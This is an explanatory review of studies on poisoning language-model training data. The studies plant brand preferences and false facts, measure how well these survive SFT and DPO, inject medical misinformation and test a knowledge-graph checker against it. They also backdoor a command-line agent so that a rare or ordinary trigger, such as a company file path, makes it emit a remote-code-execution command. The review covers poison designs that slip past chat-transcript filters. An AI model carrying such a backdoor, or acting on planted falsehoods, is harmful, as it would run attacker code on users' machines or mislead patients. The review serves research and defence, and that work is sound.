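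Zhang and colleagues used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. For products, they picked the favoured brand at random, for example Netflix over Amazon Prime Video or Fitbit over Garmin. For facts, they always favoured the wrong answer, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest or Europe being larger than Africa. They had GPT-4o generate 50 questions for each comparison, each with two answers, one for each side. They put 40 of the questions into the poison with the favoured answer and kept the other ten for testing.

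This gives 4,000 different poison dialogues and 1,000 test questions. The poison rate was again 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, apparently split among all 100 comparisons, which would give each about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. If a dialogue takes about 50 tokens, each one must have appeared about 500 times.

The test questions had new wording but concerned the same two products or facts. The researchers did not test whether a false belief spreads to related questions. For example, a model that picks Mont Blanc over Everest as the higher mountain in a direct comparison might still name Everest as the world's highest.

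For each test question i, the difference in log probability between the two answers is

dᵢ = log p(favoured answer | question i) − log p(other answer | question i),

and the score is the share of questions with dᵢ > 0. Both answers usually contain both names, so an unusual name does not by itself put one answer at a disadvantage.

This score is the share of differences above zero, so it doesn't measure how far poison moves them. Suppose a clean model has differences of −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 2 on four questions, which gives a score of 50%. If poison adds 0.25 to each, all four become positive and the score rises to 100%, although the odds in favour of the attacker's answer grow by a factor of only 1.28. On a fact the clean model reliably gets right, the difference might start at −5. Poison that moved it to −1 would multiply the odds by 55 but leave the score unchanged. A large shift in the score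 may therefore mean just that the clean model was close to undecided.

Zhang and colleagues chart the rise over the clean baseline for each model size without printing the values, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. The bias towards the attacker's answers remained after SFT and after DPO, for both products and facts. As with the gibberish backdoor, the researchers saw no clear relationship with model size. The shift is much smaller than that backdoor's near-total effect, but each comparison also had only about a hundredth as much poison.

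In one printed sample, the 7-billion-parameter chatbot answered after post-training that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. Both figures are wrong, and Texas is more than 50% larger than California. In another sample, the base model of the same size recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing, citing reasons such as better ink management. These single samples show that the poison can change what a model writes, but they don't show how often this happens.

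### How much survives SFT

Graf and colleagues give scores for both the base model and the model after SFT, so readers can calculate retention. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with an architecture like Olmo 3's, on web text from the Olmo 3 dataset. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount. They reused three of the earlier product comparisons (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna) and trained separate models for each, at poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%.

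They hand-wrote 60 questions with answers for each comparison, put 40 into the poison, and tested on the other 20. In each test, the two answers were identical except that the brand names were swapped. A score of 50% means no overall preference. SFT used only clean data, from the chat and safety parts of Olmo 3's SFT set.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, averaged over the three comparisons. Each cell gives the result for the base model, then the result after SFT, with the retention in brackets.

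| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 (60%) | 9.5 → 5.5 (58%) | 18.6 → 7.4 (40%) |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 (66%) | 16.0 → 5.3 (33%) | 20.1 → 5.6 (28%) |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 (65%) | 15.1 → 2.9 (19%) | 19.6 → 4.9 (25%) |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 (14%) | 17.6 → 2.7 (15%) | 20.7 → 0.9 (4%) |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 (21%) | 18.7 → 3.3 (18%) | 19.0 → 2.6 (14%) |

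For the smallest model at the highest rate, retention is 7.4/18.6, or 40%. For the largest model it is 2.6/19.0, or 14%.

In the base models, the highest poisoning rate produced a shift of about 20 points at every size. Raising the rate to that level added little in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, going from 0.01% to 0.1% increased the shift by only 0.3 points. At 0.1%, this model trained on about 52 million poison tokens made from 40 short dialogues, which is more than 20,000 copies of each if they average about 50 tokens, but its score was only 71.5%.

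At the lowest rate, the shift in the base models grew with size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Larger models trained on more text, so the same rate meant more poison, from about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model to 520,000 for the largest. Some models therefore had similar amounts of poison at different rates. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 poison tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 with 284,000, despite training on about ten times as much clean text. This is evidence against the simple calculation above, in which extra clean text dilutes the poison. But the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000 poison tokens, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2 with 520,000, which looks more like dilution. Larger models may also learn more from each document, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of clean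 text.

After SFT, the amount of poison hardly mattered in the largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Increasing it a hundredfold moved the remaining shift from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Even these small shifts may be noise, because Graf and colleagues report no margins of error and measure the shifts at all three poisoning rates against the same clean model's score. That score, 51.3%, is the lowest of any clean model after SFT. If it had been 53.5%, like the 709-million-parameter model's, the three shifts would be only 0.1, 1.1 and 0.5 points, so the true retention could be close to zero. The drop between the smallest and largest models is more convincing because it appears at all three rates.

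Surprisingly, the larger models lost more of the effect. All sizes had the same SFT recipe, so the largest model had the least SFT relative to its pretraining. Larger models may learn more from the same SFT examples. The learning rate could also be the cause, since it was the same at every size and developers usually lower it for larger models. Graf and colleagues did not vary the recipe, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

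### Poison without dialogue markers

A filter could easily spot poison that looks like a chat transcript, so Graf and colleagues also tested poison with "Q" and "A" labels and poison with no labels, in which the answer follows the question directly. The table shows their results at a poison rate of 0.1%, in percentage points before and after SFT.

| Labels in the poison | 65 million | 260 million | 709 million | 1.3 billion |
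|---|---|---|---|---|
| "User" and "Assistant" | 18.6 → 7.4 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 19.0 → 2.6 |
| "Q" and "A" | 18.2 → 8.1 | 19.5 → 4.2 | 17.9 → 2.8 | 19.3 → 2.2 |
| None | 17.7 → 9.0 | 19.6 → 2.0 | 17.4 → 0.1 | 18.2 → −0.3 |

The labels made little difference to the base models. After SFT, the unlabelled poison had the largest remaining effect in the smallest model, with a retention of 51%. It had almost no remaining effect in the two largest models.

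Forgetting may not explain the whole drop. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison, but they tested the SFT models in a chat template. So a fall from 18.2 to −0.3 could mean that SFT erased the preference, or that the model still has it but no longer shows it in a chat. Testing the SFT models in the poison's own format would help show which. Someone who only chats with the model would see no difference, but a hidden preference might return if a developer later trained the model for another purpose.

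The result matters for attackers who need their text to look natural, and for developers who have another model rewrite web text before training. In the test by Graf and colleagues, most of the biased claims survived such rewriting, but only 34% of the documents also kept the question-and-answer form. If larger models lose the preference more easily when the poison looks less like a chat, rewriting could weaken the effect of even the claims that survive it. Nobody has trained a model on the rewritten poison to check. The unlabelled version was still a question followed by an answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with an ordinary product review or news article.

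### Comparing the two studies

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design. The poison token counts below are calculated from the poisoning rates and training set sizes.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 604 million to 7 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training text | 100 billion tokens | About 2.6 to 52 billion tokens |
| Comparisons planted in each model | Apparently all 100 | 1 |
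| Poison tokens per comparison | About 1 million | About 26,000 to 52 million |
| Post-training | SFT and DPO on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF | SFT on chat and safety data from Olmo 3 |
| Test questions | 10 per comparison, 1,000 in all | 20 per comparison, 60 in all |

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence that the attack works on many subjects, because they tested 100 comparisons. Graf and colleagues tested only three, so one unusual pair of brands could strongly affect their average. But they have better evidence about how much SFT removes, because they measured the same preference before and after SFT.

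A preference may survive at 7 billion parameters despite the falling retention in the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues found a bias in models of up to that size, even after SFT and the additional clean training from DPO. Their SFT data, some of it from volunteers, may have removed the preference less effectively than Olmo 3's. Training the same poisoned base model on both sets of SFT data would show whether the difference in data matters.

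### False facts in continued pretraining

Developers sometimes update a finished model with continued pretraining, which is more next-token training on new text. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) used it to plant false facts in four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, from 500 million to 7 billion parameters. The study also counted the models' written answers, so it is useful for judging the likelihood scores in the other two studies.

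The researchers paired the true answer to each of 52 questions with a plausible false one. For example, the name for the inability to sleep was either insomnia or narcolepsy. The researchers restated each answer in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to social media posts, and varied the share of texts that gave the false answer. These texts made up the entire training set, so the share measures how common false statements about a subject are relative to true ones, rather than a poison rate in the usual sense.

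| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of written answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25–35% of the answers typically matched neither option. In the detailed results, more than 55% of answers were false only when 90% or 100% of the texts were false, although the abstract suggests that this happened once half of them were.

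False answers thus became more common as false texts replaced true ones, which fits the idea that untriggered poison competes with clean text. When true and false texts were equally common, the models gave the false answer at most a third of the time. When all the texts were false, the models' preferences had visibly changed after only about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens, often in sudden jumps.

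Churina and colleagues also found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. We'd expect the opposite if all the clean text from the original pretraining protected well-known facts. Their 52 questions are too few to show that famous facts are easier to overwrite, but an attacker may not need to avoid them.

To find where the change happens, the researchers measured the models' preference at each layer. When at least half of the texts were false, the preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the last layers. Copying the clean model's internal state into a poisoned model at a single point restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences. The copied state came from a model that had never seen the poison, so this result doesn't show that the poisoned model still knew the right answers.

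Unlike in this training, a developer doing a normal update would mix in large amounts of other text, which might slow or prevent the change. The poisoned models also often failed to follow instructions about answer format, so the training had damaged more than a few facts. The results show that poison can change a large share of a model's written answers, not just the probabilities of two prepared sentences. They don't show whether the false answers would survive SFT, because Churina and colleagues tested checkpoints from the continued pretraining itself.

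### From probabilities to recommendations

Most of these facts have one short correct answer, but a chatbot asked for product advice can praise both brands or decline to choose. Suppose it recommends brand A in 10% of its answers and brand B in 11%, and otherwise says that the choice depends on the user's needs. If poison reverses the two figures, a comparison of the two recommendations favors A instead of B, but the share of answers recommending A rises by only one percentage point.

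The effect on users can also be larger than the change in probability. Some applications always choose the most probable next token. In those applications, if the brand name comes early in the answer and two brands are almost tied, raising one brand's probability from 49% to 51% can switch the recommendation to that brand for everyone who asks that question.

A shift of 20 points in the likelihood score could therefore mean many changed recommendations or hardly any. Researchers could measure this without training new models by asking the poisoned and clean chatbots the same held-out questions many times and counting how often each one recommends each brand. The checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues planned to release would be enough to test models of up to 7 billion parameters.

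## Can a tiny share of false medical text corrupt a model?

One experiment suggests that a tiny share of false medical text can corrupt a model, although the measured effect is small and uncertain. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical articles, and harmful answers rose by 4.8%. The attack needs no trigger, and neither do the shifted product preferences that Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues planted. Those two groups compared the probabilities of prepared answers, whereas Alber, Yang and colleagues had people read what the models wrote.

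### Finding the medical text in a training set

Alber and colleagues worked with The Pile, a public dataset that many developers have used for pretraining. They chose 20 topics from each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, and about 4.5% of its documents mention at least one of them.

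They then looked at where the references come from. Some parts of The Pile, such as the medical papers in PubMed, have had some human moderation. Others are copies of web pages that anyone could have written. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give the unmoderated share as 27.4% of medical concepts. This must mean 27.4% of references, or about 3.8 million, because 27.4% of the 60 topics isn't a whole number.

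Moderation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. PubMed includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have since abandoned, as TechSpot points out, so a model can learn bad medical advice without any attacker.

### Replacing clean text with false articles

The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. One example, according to their hospital, NYU Langone, is a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. The researchers replaced clean text in copies of The Pile with these articles, trained models on the copies, and compared them with models trained on the original. The models had 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters.

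In the first set of experiments, the false articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on one of the three fields, according to TechSpot. The researchers then gradually reduced the poison to find the smallest amount that still had an effect. They measured these later amounts as shares of all training tokens, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the first two.

At the lowest rate, 0.001%, the poison consisted of 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. According to the researchers' own figures in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, these articles made up one million of the 100 billion training tokens and cost US$5 to generate. The smallest amount of poison that gave Zhang and colleagues a clear gibberish backdoor happened to be the same, one million tokens out of 100 billion.

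Alber and colleagues estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. They keep the poison rate at 0.001%, so the number of articles grows in proportion to the training set. The researchers poisoned only models they trained themselves, although NYU Langone describes GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the models under attack.

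It also covers only the cost of writing the articles, not the work of getting them into a developer's training data. Graf and colleagues have since developed HalfLife, an analysis that estimates how much text planted on public discussion pages ends up in training data after crawling and filtering. They argue that any assessment of a poisoning attack needs such an estimate. Alber and colleagues bypassed crawling and filtering by editing the dataset directly.

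### What the reviewers found

The models wrote passages on medical topics, and reviewers judged whether each passage could harm a patient. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written each passage. Blinding matters because harm is partly a matter of opinion, and a reviewer who expects a poisoned model to be dangerous may judge its answers more strictly.

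In the first experiments, the poisoned models produced more misinformation on the attacked topics and more harmful text on medical topics that the attack had not targeted. A developer who tested only the topics an attacker seems likely to choose would therefore miss some of the damage.

The spread has several possible explanations. A false article about one drug may also mention other drugs and diseases. The model may also have learned something more general from the poison, such as making confident medical claims without support. Or the articles' machine-written style may have done some of the damage, regardless of what they claimed. Researchers could test this last explanation by training another model on the same number of accurate articles written by GPT-3.5.

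Tian and Rizoiu used a control of this kind in a simpler setting. They further trained eight existing models on statements that named either the right or the wrong capital for a country, with everything else the same. The models then played a game in which a fixed program must pick the capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, false training lowered the share of correct picks from 88.1% to 61.7%. Picks of the planted capital accounted for only 10.3 of the 26.4 lost points, and the other new errors were picks of unrelated cities. Training on false statements can therefore cause more unplanned mistakes than training on true statements in the same style, although the mistakes here still concerned the countries in the poison.

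### How large is a rise of 4.8%?

Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.03836 for the result at 0.001%. If the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance in about 4% of such comparisons.

A rise of 4.8% could mean 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% of the clean model's rate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained incorrect information. If that is the rate of harmful answers in the same test, the clean model's rate would be roughly 2% under the first reading and roughly 7% under the second.

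| Reading of "4.8%" | Clean model | Poisoned model | Answers per model needed for P = 0.038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.2% harmful | 7% harmful | About 160 |
| Share of the clean model's rate | 6.7% harmful | 7% harmful | More than 50,000 |

The last column assumes an ordinary two-sided comparison of two proportions. Clinicians could read a few hundred passages but hardly 100,000, so the percentage-point reading is much more likely. On this reading, the poison added about 48 harmful answers per thousand. That roughly tripled the clean model's rate, but only because that rate was low. The same 48 would be a modest relative increase for a model that already gave harmful answers a fifth of the time.

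The P value also gives a rough margin of error. A two-sided P of 0.038 corresponds to an effect 2.07 times its standard error, so

standard error ≈ 4.8 / 2.07 ≈ 2.3 points,

and the 95% confidence interval is 4.8 ± 4.5, or about 0.3 to 9.3 points. If the test was one-sided, the standard error is 2.7 points and the interval includes zero. The true effect at this rate could therefore be about twice the reported one or close to nothing.

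This margin covers only the choice of answers, not chance differences between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu measured this kind of difference by repeating their training with five random seeds. In their smallest model, with 500 million parameters, the rate at which clean versions picked the planted capital had a standard deviation of 4.9 points, about as large as the effect of the vaccine articles. In the other seven models, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.4 points. Their test asked about capital cities rather than medicine, but the vaccine articles' effect of 4.8 points in one small model would be more convincing if it reappeared with other seeds.

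### Competing with accurate text

An attacker who spreads falsehoods about vaccines has to compete with a large amount of accurate text. The Pile has about 233,000 references to the average topic in the study. If vaccines are typical, the 2,000 false articles were less than 1% of the dataset's text on the subject. In experiments by Churina and colleagues, a 10% share of false texts led to 5–9% false answers. If the effect is proportional, a share below 1% should add less than one percentage point of false answers.

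The measured rise is several times that, though the lower end of its margin of error is not. The rise is larger possibly because references are often only passing mentions, while each poison article is a long argument for a falsehood. The false claims may also have been so unusual that few clean documents directly contradict them. The comparison is rough because Churina and colleagues tested single facts with one correct answer, while the reviewers judged the harm in whole passages.

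Some of the competing text is false even though nobody planted it. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, searched public pretraining datasets for 12 disputed or debunked medical associations, such as the one between vaccines and autism. They estimated how many documents support and how many refute each claim, then questioned models trained on these datasets. In some questions, they asked whether there was any evidence for the claim. In others, they presented the claim as true and asked how the supposed cause produced the disease.

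A considerable share of the documents supported the claims, which models sometimes repeated. Models' agreement with a claim tracked the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number. This fits the idea that untriggered poison competes with clean text, but it is a correlation across only 12 claims. Claims with many supporters on the web may also differ from others in ways that affect the model, such as how often people discuss them.

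### Attempts to repair the model

Alber and colleagues tried to make a poisoned model safer without retraining it from scratch. They changed the prompts, gave the model relevant documents through retrieval-augmented generation, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. None of these methods solved the problem.

Retrieval is the most surprising failure, because accurate documents in the input should help a model that has learned something false. Artsi and colleagues recommend retrieval as a defence against hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up without any attack. But retrieval only helps if the model relies on the documents more than on its training, and small models often use long inputs poorly.

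Fine-tuning failed to remove the harm, but this is weaker evidence of persistence than Zhang and colleagues' results after SFT and DPO. A small model can keep giving harmful answers after fine-tuning simply because it knows little medicine, so only a clean baseline with the same fine-tuning would show how much of the harm comes from the poison. The result also doesn't contradict Graf and colleagues' finding that SFT removed most of a planted product preference, because a preference between two brands is a poor guide to the quality of medical advice.

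A more direct repair is to train the model on the correct facts, which Tian and Rizoiu tried with the false capitals. They first continued training on text that left out the affected countries, but the models then gave the false city on more prompts, 146 out of 165, up from 121. Training on true statements about the same countries worked much better, but the result depended on how the poison had entered the data.

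| Original poisoning | Preference for the right capital after correction | Correct picks in the game after correction |
|---|---|---|
| False statements replaced the true ones | 96.4–100% | 10.8% (clean models with the same correction: 88.4%) |
| False statements stood beside the true ones | 98.8% | 82.7% (before correction: 88.8%) |

With eight cards, random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. So in the first case the models named the right capital when asked directly but could no longer use that knowledge. The second case is closer to web poisoning, because an outsider can publish false articles but can't delete the accurate ones. In that case, the models kept most of the ability after correction, and poisoned models did better than clean ones in some comparisons and worse in others. Tian and Rizoiu used a single model and three runs for the correction experiments that compare poisoned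 and clean models this closely.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Since they could not repair the model, Alber and colleagues built a program that checks its answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms linked by named relations. For example, an entry might record that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. The program identifies the medical terms in an answer and how the answer relates them, then flags any statement it can't find in the graph.

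The check doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, and the same statement always gets the same verdict. NYU Langone adds that it runs almost in real time on ordinary consumer hardware. In a test on output from poisoned models, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content (its recall). Artsi and colleagues report a precision of 81.3%, which is the share of flagged content that really was harmful, and an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the two measures:

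F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The reported F1 and recall imply a precision of about 80.3%, so one of the three figures is slightly off.

Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where most answers are harmless. If half of the test passages were harmful, a precision of 80.3% means that the program also flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if it screened 1,000 answers of which 70 were harmful, it would catch 64 of the harmful answers but also flag about 210 harmless ones. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. A hospital could send flagged answers to a doctor for review, but a public chatbot that blocked them would withhold a lot of good advice.

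The graph also has to contain the relevant facts. If a new treatment is missing from it, the program would wrongly flag accurate text about that treatment. The program also can't catch advice that is dangerous only because it leaves something out, such as a warning not to combine two drugs, since that advice contains no false statement.

Checking only for specific false figures can also miss false claims. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, the model mentioned arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search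 for that number would have missed more than half of them. A medical knowledge graph stores relations between concepts, so it is better suited to catching this kind of falsehood than a search for particular figures, but it would need separate entries to catch a wrong dose of the right drug.

### A result without a replication

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the experiment at 0.001%. Carew considers its reliance on a single training dataset a significant limitation. Another limitation is that the models were small. A larger model might learn the falsehoods faster, or be better at detecting that they contradict the rest of its training data. The models whose harmful answers the reviewers counted also lacked the SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning that a commercial chatbot gets. A chatbot trained to be cautious might refer the user to a doctor instead of completing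 a false claim.

In the closest later experiments, the Facebook posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, more than a thousand times the rate of the vaccine articles, and training started from a finished model. These experiments support the general claim that false text can change what a model writes when no trigger is present, but not the claim that 0.001% is enough.

Some other attacks on medical models need more access than publishing on the web. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false facts by editing 1.1% of a finished model's weights. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* covers attackers who control the prompt or the fine-tuning data. For medical tools already in use, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 article,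 often describes prompt injection as more urgent than data poisoning. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or a clinical note change the model's behaviour when it processes the text, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model.

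## Can it make an AI agent take harmful actions?

Poisoned pretraining data can make a small AI agent produce an attacker's command. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of a 4-billion-parameter model, then trained it to work on the command line, the text interface where people type instructions for a computer. When the trigger was one that occurs in normal work, the agent produced the attacker's command about half the time in a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was an unusual string, those figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

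A bad answer from a chatbot usually does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent can run its output on the user's machine immediately. The command in this experiment downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, which security researchers call remote code execution. The attacker can change the script at any time, for example to copy passwords one week and delete files the next, without altering the model again.

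### Building the agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. Even the largest model therefore had more than the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, unlike the 7-billion-parameter model of Zhang and colleagues. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens.

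Post-training used only clean data and followed the same order of stages as Olmo 3.

| Stage | Clean data | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 135,000 examples, half command-line work and half general instructions, plus about 15,000 safe answers from HH-RLHF | 5 |
| DPO | 9,369 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF | 3 |
| RLVR with GRPO | 200 command-line tasks with an automatic check | 10 |

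The researchers trained every model at the 0.1% rate three times with different random seeds. With three sizes, two triggers and two kinds of poison, that makes 36 poisoned models. The repeats matter because chance had a large effect on the results below.

### Two ways to write the poison

A language model wrote the poison documents on many technical topics and in many styles. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration is a dialogue in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the attacker's command. A declaration is ordinary prose that presents the command as normal practice in a certain situation.

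As a harmless example, suppose someone wants a model to send every blue-stamped invoice to the accounts department. A demonstration would be a chat in which a user mentions such an invoice and the assistant forwards it to accounts. A declaration would be a sentence in an office handbook saying that blue-stamped invoices go to accounts.

The demonstrations follow the chat-style poison of Zhang and colleagues. Hu and colleagues wrote them in 32 chat templates, none of which was the agent's own. The declarations come from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents that all present some claim as true. The declarations contain no chat markers, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts would miss them.

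### Rare and ordinary triggers

The rare trigger is a string that does not occur in normal text, so an attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. This resembles prompt injection, except that the planted string is meaningless rather than an instruction. To test the trigger, the researchers wrote 1,000 harmless command-line tasks and added a short excerpt, such as from a chat or log, that contained the string.

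The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains the name of a chosen company. Computers at that company may well have such paths, so an employee could set off the backdoor with a normal request. The attacker would need no access to the employee's machine or to anything the agent reads. The company could delete a rare string from the agent's input, but it couldn't delete these paths because the agent needs them to do its work. The test used 995 requests to set up software or machines, with paths that appeared in none of the poison documents.

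The agents had learned the general pattern rather than memorizing specific paths. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter agents produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison. The exact position of the rare trigger also made little difference. At this size, the final success rate was 12.5% when the researchers inserted the trigger at a random point in the task and 10.5% when they inserted it in an excerpt.

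### Success in 32 attempts

These percentages are Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If each attempt at a prompt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)³², which is about 28% when p is 1%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a behaviour too rare to show up in a small safety test can still appear once a model answers billions of requests.

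The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-parameter agents with declarations at a 0.1% poison rate, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and measure | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 attempts | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary, single attempt | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare, 32 attempts | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
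| Rare, single attempt | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The backdoor mostly appears after SFT because the base model hasn't yet learned the agent's chat format. DPO and GRPO then change the rates very little.

With the rare trigger, the agents reached a Pass@32 of only 10.5%, although the formula gives 44% for a 1.8% chance per attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of gap. The formula holds for each prompt, but not for an average over prompts with different probabilities. Suppose the trigger works in 18% of attempts on ten prompts out of 100 and never on the other 90. The average success rate is 1.8%, but Pass@32 is only about 10%, because more attempts don't help on the 90 prompts.

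The real agents behaved much like this example. On the prompts where the rare trigger worked at all, it worked in about 17% of attempts (1.8 divided by 10.5). The equivalent figure for the ordinary trigger was 55%.

Pass@32 can therefore understate the danger to someone who uses an agent for many different jobs. It repeats each prompt 32 times, while a working agent would encounter the trigger in 32 different tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of the test prompts, an agent with a 1.8% success rate would have a 44% chance of producing the command at least once. However, 1.8% is the average for three agents whose rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.0%, so the chance would range from about 6% to 73%, depending on the seed.

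### Differences between designs and sizes

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. The table shows Pass@32 after GRPO at a poison rate of 0.1%, with the lowest and highest results from the three seeds in brackets.

| Poison and trigger | 600 million | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, ordinary | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |
| Declarations, rare | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
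| Demonstrations, ordinary | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 0.3% (0.0–0.9) | 3.2% (1.4–5.9) |
| Demonstrations, rare | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 0.0% (0.0–0.1) |

Hu and colleagues write that success rises with model size in every configuration. The averages do rise for declarations, but results vary so much between seeds that the ranges for neighbouring sizes mostly overlap. The exception is the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger, where the larger model's worst seed did better than the smaller model's best. The rare trigger with demonstrations shows no trend because it almost never worked. Other poisoning experiments give conflicting results on whether the rise would continue in much larger models.

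### What the control tests rule out

Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to clean models, which never produced the attacker's command. This was almost certain in advance, because the command contains the address of the attacker's server, which a clean model has never seen. Giving poisoned models prompts without the trigger is a more useful test. The finished agents never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. On the rare-trigger tasks, with the trigger string removed or replaced by a neutral identifier, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts, and at most 1.0% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 attempts. The rare trigger therefore clearly had an effect in the larger agents.

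Hu and colleagues report no equivalent test for the ordinary trigger, using the same requests without the company's name in the path. All of this trigger's prompts ask the agent to set something up, and in one printed example the user explicitly asks for a remote setup script, which is close to what the attacker's command does. The poisoned agents may have learned to use that command for setup work more generally. If so, the backdoor would affect more people but would also be easier to notice.

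The triggers were also tested on different tasks, which complicates the comparison between them. The rare-trigger tasks excluded requests to download or install anything, because such a request might set off the command by itself. The rare trigger therefore had to make the agent abandon an unrelated job, while the ordinary trigger only had to change how it did a related one. The gap between 10.5% and 92.7% reflects the effects of both trigger and task. Testing each trigger on both sets of tasks would separate these effects.

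### Why prose may work better than dialogues

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. Declarations, they suggest, teach something like a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training teaches the agent how to use the command line but never corrects that belief, so the agent acts on it.

Work on synthetic documents makes this plausible. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on 40,000 invented documents per false claim, mixed with the same number of web pages. One set of documents claimed that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The trained models used such claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended them when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic science held up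 less well. A made-up rule about setting up a computer contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should be among the easier claims to plant.

Earlier experiments found much weaker effects. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on dialogues in which it refused to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. The statements multiplied the odds of an answer by only about 1.8. The dialogues directly contradicted the statements, whereas the clean post-training data of Hu and colleagues presumably contained nothing about the trigger, which may be why their declarations had a much stronger effect.

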